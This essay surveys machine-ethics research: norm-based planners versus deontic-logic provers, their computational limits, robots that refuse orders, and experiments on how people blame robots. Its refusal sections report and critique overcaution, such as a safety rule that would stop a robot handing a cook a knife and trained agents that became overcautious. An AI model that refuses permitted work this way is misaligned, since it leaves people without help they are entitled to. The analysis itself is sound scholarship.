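Scheutz's planner could not so easily distinguish switching the trolley from pushing a person in front of it. If its only relevant norm is against people dying, both actions kill one person and save two, so apart from discounting, the planner would rank them equally. Someone could add a norm against pushing people in front of trolleys, but that norm would cover only trolley cases. A general norm against using a person as a means would depend on what would have happened without that person, but the planner's formulas describe only what happens in an actual course of events.

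They also leave out intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. The second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Their method permits the first system's action and rejects the second's, even though the behaviour is the same. The method needs access to the system's intentions, so they accept that it cannot verify a complete black box.

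Another objection is that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for checking whether a system complies with real-life norms, as *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014) argues. A formula such as "the rooms are always clean" describes what happens, not what ought to happen. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every formula on the robot's list as an obligation. This lets the robot choose actions by cost, but it cannot reason from one obligation to another, and they suggest adding deontic operators later.

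The planner's advantage is that it can handle uncertainty. It can compare a small chance of injury with a certain interruption, while the trolley proof assumes that the switch works and that everyone stays put. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty. They began to address this the same year in *Strength Factors* (2017), which attaches degrees of strength to beliefs. Bringsjord's RAIR Lab (2022) has since listed papers on ethical reasoning under uncertainty and on combining likelihood with formal planning, so the two approaches now differ less on this point.

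### When duties conflict

Kasenberg and Scheutz have another complaint about logic-based methods, which is that they suffer from normative explosion, where two conflicting duties make everything obligatory. Suppose a robot ought to give a patient a drug and also ought not to give it. In standard deontic logic, the derivation runs as follows:

1. "If the robot does not give the drug, then if it does give the drug, it floods the ward" is true by logic alone, because the robot cannot both give and not give the drug.
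2. Standard deontic logic makes every logical truth obligatory, so this sentence is obligatory too.
3. The logic also allows obligation to pass through "if": if "A implies B" is obligatory and A is obligatory, then B is obligatory.
4. Applying this step twice, once for each of the robot's duties, gives the result that the robot ought to flood the ward.

The same argument would work for any action other than flooding. Scheutz's planner avoids this problem because it assigns a penalty to the conflict and never derives one obligation from another.

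Bringsjord knew that standard deontic logic was inadequate. The 2006 paper includes a puzzle from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about a surgeon, Jones, who ought to operate. It ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient he will. If he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. He doesn't operate. This situation is possible, yet standard deontic logic implies both that Jones ought to tell the patient and that he ought not to. Bringsjord and colleagues listed such cases, in which someone has already failed in a duty, as an unsolved problem for their method.

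Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that the conditional "ought" in the later calculus blocks the standard contradictions. The published rules support this claim for explosion, since they contain no equivalent of steps 2 and 3 above for obligations. The complaint therefore applies to standard deontic logic but not to this calculus.

A robot that avoids explosion still has to decide what to do. The calculus turns a duty that the robot believes it has into an intention, so conflicting duties can produce intentions that it cannot carry out together. In a demonstration by the RAIR Lab, a robot has to help every injured soldier but has only one health pack for two soldiers. The robot recognises the dilemma and looks for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose. That is better than freezing, but it gives the robot no reason for its choice, whereas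 Scheutz's robot can base its choice on the weights of its norms.

*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) deals with conflicting evidence. Its reasoning is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. In its example, a military squad has intelligence that terrorists are using an old hospital building, and must determine whether it may destroy the building. An "adjudicator" program applies the doctrine of double effect, and the open question is whether the good would sufficiently outweigh the harm. The table shows the strength, on a scale from 1 to 4, that the program assigns to the belief that it would not.

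| Report received | What it implies about the strike | Strength of belief that the strike fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Fails the test | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone detects someone both inside and not inside | No conclusion | 2 |
| Radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Passes the test | 1 |
| The repaired drone sees two civilians with a car engine | Fails the test | 3 |

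The adjudicator refuses to sanction the strike, and the contradictory report does not lead it to believe everything, which is what the example is meant to show. The refusal looks right, but partly for a bad reason. The strength the adjudicator assigns to a belief depends on how many sources hold it, and the final result rests on two sources against one. One of those two is the high-altitude drone, whose report that the building is empty contradicts both the radar and the repaired drone. Without the high-altitude drone, the count would be one against one.

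### Twenty norms

Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the time and memory their method needs grow exponentially, which quickly makes it intractable for moderately sized sets of norms. This growth occurs because the combined model has to track the state of the world and of every norm's automaton.

Suppose that each automaton has three states. The four norms of the vacuum robot then multiply the number of world states by up to 3⁴, or 81, and each physical action comes with 2⁴, or 16, combinations of "keep" and "suspend". With 20 norms the multipliers are:

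3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 for the states

2²⁰ = 1,048,576 for the actions

A world with only 100 states would grow to about 350 billion states. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take 2.8 terabytes, and the planner would have to repeatedly compare more than a million options in each state until its estimates settled.

These figures are upper bounds, since some combinations may never occur. With two states per automaton instead of three, the first multiplier would fall to about a million, but every further norm would still double it, and a household has far more than 20 norms. Planning once in advance helps if the norms stay fixed, but Scheutz wants people to be able to teach the robot new norms, and each one changes the model the planner has to solve.

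The problem is different for theorem proving, where a new norm adds a formula to the premises instead of multiplying the size of a table, so its effect on computation can't be calculated in the same way. In 2006 Bringsjord and his co-authors estimated that a robot would need no more than about four million formulas, including its knowledge of the world, and argued that existing systems could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. The trolley case has only 39 formulas, which is too small to be much of a test of that claim.

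The robot's reasoner is also not guaranteed to reach an answer, because first-order logic, which the calculus contains, is undecidable. No program can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from the premises. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if one exists, but may never end if none does. This is awkward for a method that permits some actions because no proof of a prohibition exists. Ten seconds of searching without finding a proof doesn't show that there isn't one. A robot that acts anyway may do something forbidden, while always waiting for the search to end could leave it doing nothing. When there is time, the sensible option is to ask a human overseer.

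Simpler logics avoid this. The one in the intensive care example is decidable, but it lacks the later calculus's operators for belief and intention.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a robot could use heuristics to pick out the norms likely to be relevant. If only four of the 20 norms applied in the kitchen, the multipliers would return to 81 and 16. The suggestion fits Malle's finding that most norms belong to a single everyday scene, but Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test it. It also brings back the coverage problem, since the robot incurs no penalty for violating a norm it wrongly leaves out. The robot would also have to keep a log of past events, because some norms depend on them. If a patient withdraws consent before the robot loads the norm about consent, the robot has to find the withdrawal in its log.

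Approximate planning would accept a good enough policy instead of searching for the optimal one. Planners for other large problems often work this way, but Kasenberg and Scheutz do not report testing it with conflicting norms. An approximation might miss rare but serious violations, which matter most.

Bringsjord's four levels reduce computation in another way, by reserving proof for the situations that the quick check flags. The savings would be large in ordinary life, provided that the check rarely misses a serious case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also propose a library of common proof patterns, so that the prover doesn't have to start from scratch each time. They are "cautiously optimistic", because people who verify software routinely face undecidable problems and still get useful results.

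The measurements so far come from small examples. Govindarajulu and colleagues had no similar system for the calculus to compare ShadowProver with, and in 2019 they had not yet proved that its algorithm derives only valid conclusions and finds all of them. In the hospital case, the defeasible reasoning took 2.9 to 3.8 seconds for each of the four reports, and Bringsjord and colleagues had implemented only part of it. Four seconds is too long for a warehouse robot about to stop in front of a running worker, though a squad deciding whether to destroy a building can wait that long.

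## Influence on human-robot interaction, robot ethics and former students

Some of Scheutz's ideas need only a handful of norms, so computational demands hardly affect them. One is that a robot should be able to refuse an order and give its reason. Other researchers have since extended and criticised this idea.

### Robots that refuse orders

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, gave DIARC a mechanism for rejecting instructions. They list five questions that a robot should settle before it agrees to do X:

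1. Knowledge: does it know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Goal priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role and obligation: does its role oblige it to do X?
5. Normative permissibility: would doing X violate a norm?

One rule combines role and permissibility:

obliged to do X, and not permitted to refrain from X ⇒ adopt X as a goal

A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for goals reserved for an administrator. The robot may refrain from an unsafe action, meaning one that could harm any agent, including the robot itself.

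In the demonstration, a person tells a small Nao robot to sit down and stand up, and it does both. The person then tells it to walk forward, although it is at the edge of the surface it stands on. The robot has no information about a hazard yet, so it adopts the goal, but its sonar check finds no support ahead and the goal fails. It replies, "Sorry, I cannot do that as there is no support ahead." When the person repeats the order, the robot's beliefs already include the missing support, so it infers that walking is unsafe and does not adopt the goal. It answers, "But, it is unsafe." The person promises to catch it, which creates an exception to the safety rule, and the robot walks when ordered again.

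The exchange shows what Scheutz wants from explicit norms, because the robot explains its refusal in a way that lets the person know what would have to change. But the robot has no way to check whether the person can or will keep the promise to catch it. Briggs and Scheutz also hand-coded part of the explanation mechanism for particular cases, and they present the dialogue as a proof of concept.

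The safety rule also makes the robot refuse any action that it recognises could cause harm, however unlikely the harm is. In Robohub's *Why robots need to be able to say ‘No’* (2016), Scheutz writes that if an action could cause harm, the robot is "allowed to not perform it", but under the rule for adopting goals, the robot refuses whenever it has permission to refrain. The demonstration avoids this problem because the robot has information about only one hazard. A kitchen robot with information about the dangers of knives would never hand one to a cook. Scheutz acknowledged that his laboratory's programs were far from handling everyday cases, such as a child asking a robot to throw a ball near an open window.

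In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen and five researchers at Manchester, including Farrell, build directly on the five questions. They sort the questions by the kind of reason each gives for refusing. Knowledge and capacity give objective reasons, timing gives a practical one, and role and permissibility give normative ones. Their objection that the 2015 process ignores the robot's own schedule is only partly right. The list includes "goal priority", but Briggs and Scheutz say little about how a robot should weigh a new order against its current task.

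The larger addition is a right of override. In the 2015 dialogue, the person gets past the refusal by giving the robot a new fact. Slavkovik and her co-authors would also let a user insist, provided that the user has the authority and accepts liability. Their proposal is a position paper without an experiment, and its limits on overriding are hard to defend:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
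|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

They would not let a user override a robot's refusal when it protects bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to the risk. One of their examples of an unethical order is to send phishing emails, whose recipients can't consent either. Yet under their scheme, a user who argued the point with the robot and accepted liability could make it send the emails.

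Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, cite earlier research on robots that refuse commands, but their robots learn when to refuse. In their simulation, an agent receives commands of uncertain risk and can respond in seven ways: complying, refusing in one of four ways, asking for clarification or proposing an alternative. They trained agents with four types of simulated user and tested them on three others. Removing the option to comply when the risk was high eliminated unsafe compliance, whereas training with a safety penalty made agents overcautious. A fixed prohibition constraining a learned policy therefore worked well. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had proposed a similar hybrid, but the similarity does not show that Kuzmenko and Shvai took the idea from them. The study's trust scores were also simulated, using formulas fitted to people's ratings of short scenarios.

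### How to word a refusal

*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments by Briggs and Scheutz on whether people heed a robot's refusal. Participants ordered a robot to knock down towers of soda cans. The robot protested when told to destroy the red tower, which it had just built, and gave in only after three repeated requests. Nearly everyone who met the protest while other towers were still standing sent the robot to those instead. Those who later came back to the red tower usually ordered the robot to knock it down again, but between a third and a half of all participants ended the task before the robot gave in. A hidden human operator controlled the robot, so the experiments don't show whether a robot can tell when to refuse.

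Ryan Blake Jackson, Tom Williams and their co-authors then tested the wording. They recruited 60 people online and analysed the answers of 58. Each participant watched videos in which a Pepper robot teaches two people to play Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other either asks for a hint about how to win or asks the robot to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot responds with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or a rebuke ("It's wrong!"). Every participant saw all four combinations of request and response.

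Participants found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and the robot became clearly less likeable only in that combination. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft for the wallet. The gentler wording therefore seems safer when a robot is unsure how serious a request is. A robot that stores how strongly people demand each norm would have some of the information it needs to choose its tone.

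A robot told to destroy a notebook can also suggest that it is willing to do so by asking "Do you mean the red notebook or the green one?" *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) describes a robot that instead says the action is forbidden. People rated it as more intelligent, although its sentences were clumsy. It could say that it cannot destroy the green notebook "because destroy is forbidden action" and then repeat this for the red one.

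Briggs and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid purely neural text generation in morally sensitive settings. The wording experiment doesn't support this, since the researchers scripted all the responses and tested no neural system. The experiment shows that tone matters, and a language model might well handle tone better than a template. Their stronger argument, originally made by Scheutz, is that a robot can't give its real reason if it doesn't represent the principle behind it.

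### Whether people expect the same of robots

Scheutz defines norms by what a community demands. If people demand different things of robots than of one another, a robot can't simply copy human norms. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) were the first to compare these demands, in two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read about a human or a "state-of-the-art" repair robot that could sacrifice one person to save four. The agent either did so or did nothing, and participants judged whether the choice was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the agent deserved.

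Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, even though they generally found the sacrifice permissible. According to the summary in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, the robot received almost as much blame for doing nothing as for acting. The results therefore show a difference in how participants blamed the robot and the human, not a clear demand that robots sacrifice people.

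In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle, Scheutz and their co-authors report mixed results from three follow-up experiments, with 633, 941 and 423 participants. In the first, the agent could divert a runaway train in a coal mine, and drawings showed it as a human, a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI. In the third, the agent could drop a cart onto the track to slow the train, and some participants read only text. The table gives average blame, rated on a slider from "none at all" to "the most blame possible".

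| Experiment | Agent | Blame for acting | Blame for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, with drawings | Human | 47.9 | 27.8 |
| First, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 24.0 | 31.4 |
| Third, text only | Human | 53.0 | 22.3 |
| Third, text only | Robot | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Third, with drawings | Human | 49.9 | 32.2 |
| Third, with drawings | Mechanical robot | 33.6 | 38.7 |

The figures for the first experiment come from participants who read a neutral description. When the wording emphasized the person who would die, the difference between human and robot disappeared. The researchers acknowledge that the second experiment did not reproduce the effect. In it, participants blamed every kind of agent more for acting than for not acting.

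Malle and Scheutz count the third experiment as a success, but its evidence is weak. Their p-value for the text-only comparison, 0.031, is half the usual two-sided value for the same statistic, and the p-value for the comparison with drawings was 0.08. By the conventional threshold of 0.05, the effect was clear only in the first experiment. It did not appear in judgments of wrongness in any of the three.

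They also conclude that people apply the different standard only to mechanical-looking robots, since blame for the humanoid followed the human pattern. But when they compared the two robots directly in the first experiment, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Finding a reliable difference from a human for the mechanical robot but not for the humanoid does not prove that the two robots differ from each other.

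Later studies support parts of the original finding. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) found parallel patterns in Japan and the United States, with more blame for robots that fail to intervene. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz) found in three studies of a national security dilemma that people seem to apply the same norms to artificial agents and humans but assign them different amounts of blame. If this is right, a robot can use human norms to learn what to do but not to predict how people will react.

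Researchers outside the group have narrowed the claim further. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* found that when doing nothing was not an option, people judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent accident victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident, so they don't simply want robots to save the greatest number. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that people blamed agents for violating norms, and that it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine.

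### What former students took with them

Daniel Kasenberg's planner and norm-inference method came from the Tufts laboratory, so they are part of the programme, not evidence of its influence elsewhere. The same is true of a 2016 workshop paper on basic norms in a robot architecture by Vasanth Sarathy, Jason Wilson, Thomas Arnold and Scheutz. Arnold and Malle are Scheutz's collaborators, not his former students.

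Gordon Briggs stayed closest to the original approach. By 2021 he was at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and he and his co-authors still held that a robot needs explicit ethical principles to justify its decisions.

Williams, at the Colorado School of Mines, has moved further away. He has explored designs based on Confucian role ethics, which starts from people's relationships and roles instead of from the individual. His joint paper with Briggs and Scheutz illustrates why roles matter with three examples: a robot follows a stranger who asks it to; a care-home robot leaves the common room, where it is supposed to stay, because one resident wants help elsewhere; and a robot asked by a contractor for another plank tears one off the neighbour's fence. The paper suggests that robots may need to combine norms with a network of roles and a record of which actions count as benevolent for someone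 in each role.

This is a mild criticism of a design that uses norms alone, and Scheutz co-authored it. The 2015 mechanism already had roles, but they determined only whose orders the robot must obey. In role ethics, a role also determines what it means to act well. A defender of explicit norms could write the role into the norm's context ("a carer in the common room ought to stay there"), as Malle, Bello and Scheutz allow. That works for duties one can list but less well for benevolence, because what a good carer does depends on the particular relationship, and a list of duties may leave out most of it.

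Wilson's link to Scheutz is the best documented. Wilson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists Scheutz and Linda Tickle-Degnen as supervisors of his 2017 Tufts doctorate, on a robot designed to preserve the dignity of older adults. He has been an assistant professor at Franklin & Marshall College since 2020 and has taught a course on machine ethics there. Much of his research concerns when a robot should help someone with a task such as sorting medication, and how it can help without taking over. His guiding principles are dignity and autonomy, which are hard to express as a list of permitted and forbidden actions.

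Scheutz's own Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory at Tufts has become less strict about methods. It lists a current doctoral student, Daniel Little, whose interests include using reinforcement learning to teach robots normative behaviour.

### Uptake in value alignment

Outside robotics, the approach has most clearly influenced *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), a paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* by the business-school scholars Kim, Hooker and Donaldson. They write that their work is "indebted" to the 2017 critique of inverse reinforcement learning, and they adopt its proposal that explicit rules should constrain what a machine learns.

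They argue that a machine that learns ethical norms from observation infers what people ought to do from what they in fact do, which is the mistake they want to avoid. In their own design, the machine learns only facts. The designers derive a "test proposition" for each planned action from moral philosophy's principles of generalisation, autonomy and utility. The action is ethical only if its test proposition is true, which machine learning may help to determine. A care robot, for example, could learn from data whether a certain dose is likely to kill, but it would not learn from nurses that killing is wrong.

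This objection applies to Scheutz's norm inference as well as to learned rewards, because being readable does not make a norm inferred from a prejudiced community any better justified. Scheutz could reply that most of the norms a household robot needs, such as where to queue or when to keep quiet, are conventions, and that what people demand of one another is the right evidence for conventions. This reply fails for serious moral norms. For those, Scheutz advises beginning with law and broad principles, which is close to the position of Kim, Hooker and Donaldson. Their position also has a problem, since someone has to choose the principles, and they say they do not attempt to defend theirs in the paper.

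### Moral competence as a set of parts

Malle and Scheutz divide moral competence into elements such as a norm system and moral communication, and Malle adds that a robot might have some but not others. In *Moral Competence and Moral Orientation in Robots* (2019), Schmiljun agrees that robots need moral competence but objects to treating it as a collection of parts that designers can swap or leave out. He draws on the psychologist Georg Lind, who holds that moral behaviour has two inseparable aspects, competence and orientation. Competence is the ability to resolve conflicts through thought and discussion instead of violence or deceit. Orientation, the affective aspect, consists of the moral principles a person prefers. Schmiljun argues that Malle and Scheutz concentrate on competence and neglect orientation.

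The charge of neglect is overstated. Their list includes affect, and a robot that ranks its norms already has something like a preference among principles. It has no feelings about those principles, but Schmiljun doesn't show that this would make it act worse.

He has a better case on separability. The robot at the edge could explain its refusal because the belief that blocked the action also supplied the explanation. If engineers removed the norm but kept the robot's ability to talk, it could still produce an excuse, but that excuse would no longer be the reason for what it did. Although engineers can build the parts one at a time, they can't judge the moral worth of any part without the others.

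### The spirit of a norm

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz argued that no existing approach to machine ethics, whether based on logic or data, had dealt with the "spirit" of a norm. By this they mean the "often unstated criteria for following a norm amid changing circumstances". For example, a robot moving through a crowded corridor should let people pass and warn anyone it comes up behind. It should also understand how an emergency changes these expectations, and why someone might reasonably ignore them.

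The care robot that cannot reach its supervisor shows why a rule's purpose matters as well as its wording. The rule against giving drugs without permission might exist to prevent overdoses, in which case a small dose that is known to be safe may respect its spirit. But the same rule might exist to make sure that a human takes responsibility, in which case any dose given without permission violates its spirit.

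One remedy is to store each norm's purpose with the norm. Slavkovik and colleagues ask for something similar when they say that a robot refusing on normative grounds should explain why the norm exists. But a written purpose also needs interpretation, as does any rule for interpreting it, so at some point the robot has to judge a case without another rule to guide it. Arnold and Scheutz accept this in part, since they call for combining common-sense inference with data-driven learning, while maintaining that techniques such as reinforcement learning are inadequate alone. This is a real concession to Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's case against literal codes, and it leaves explicit norms with the smaller role of setting limits and providing reasons that people can check.

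### Whether machines should have moral tasks at all

Some critics would avoid these problems by not building machines that could harm people. Malle and Scheutz mention this view and counter it with the argument that nobody can realistically stop the spread of autonomous robots, so designers should make them morally competent. This argument rests on a prediction about what people will do, which doesn't show that they should do it. Governments can ban a particular use, such as letting a machine choose whom to kill, even if they can't stop robots in general.

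Scheutz's everyday examples are a better reply. A car told to reverse while a dog is asleep behind it faces a morally significant choice, even though nobody meant to give it one. Leaving moral reasoning out of the car would not remove the danger to the dog. This supports giving robots the ability to notice harm and refuse commands that would cause it, which is much less than giving them the authority to decide who lives.

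Public attitudes suggest a similar limit. In the three follow-up experiments on the mining dilemma, between 23 and 35.5 per cent of participants explicitly rejected artificial agents as targets of blame, and some held the programmers responsible. If a robot overrides a norm and someone dies, many people will probably want to hold a human responsible, however well the robot can explain its decision.
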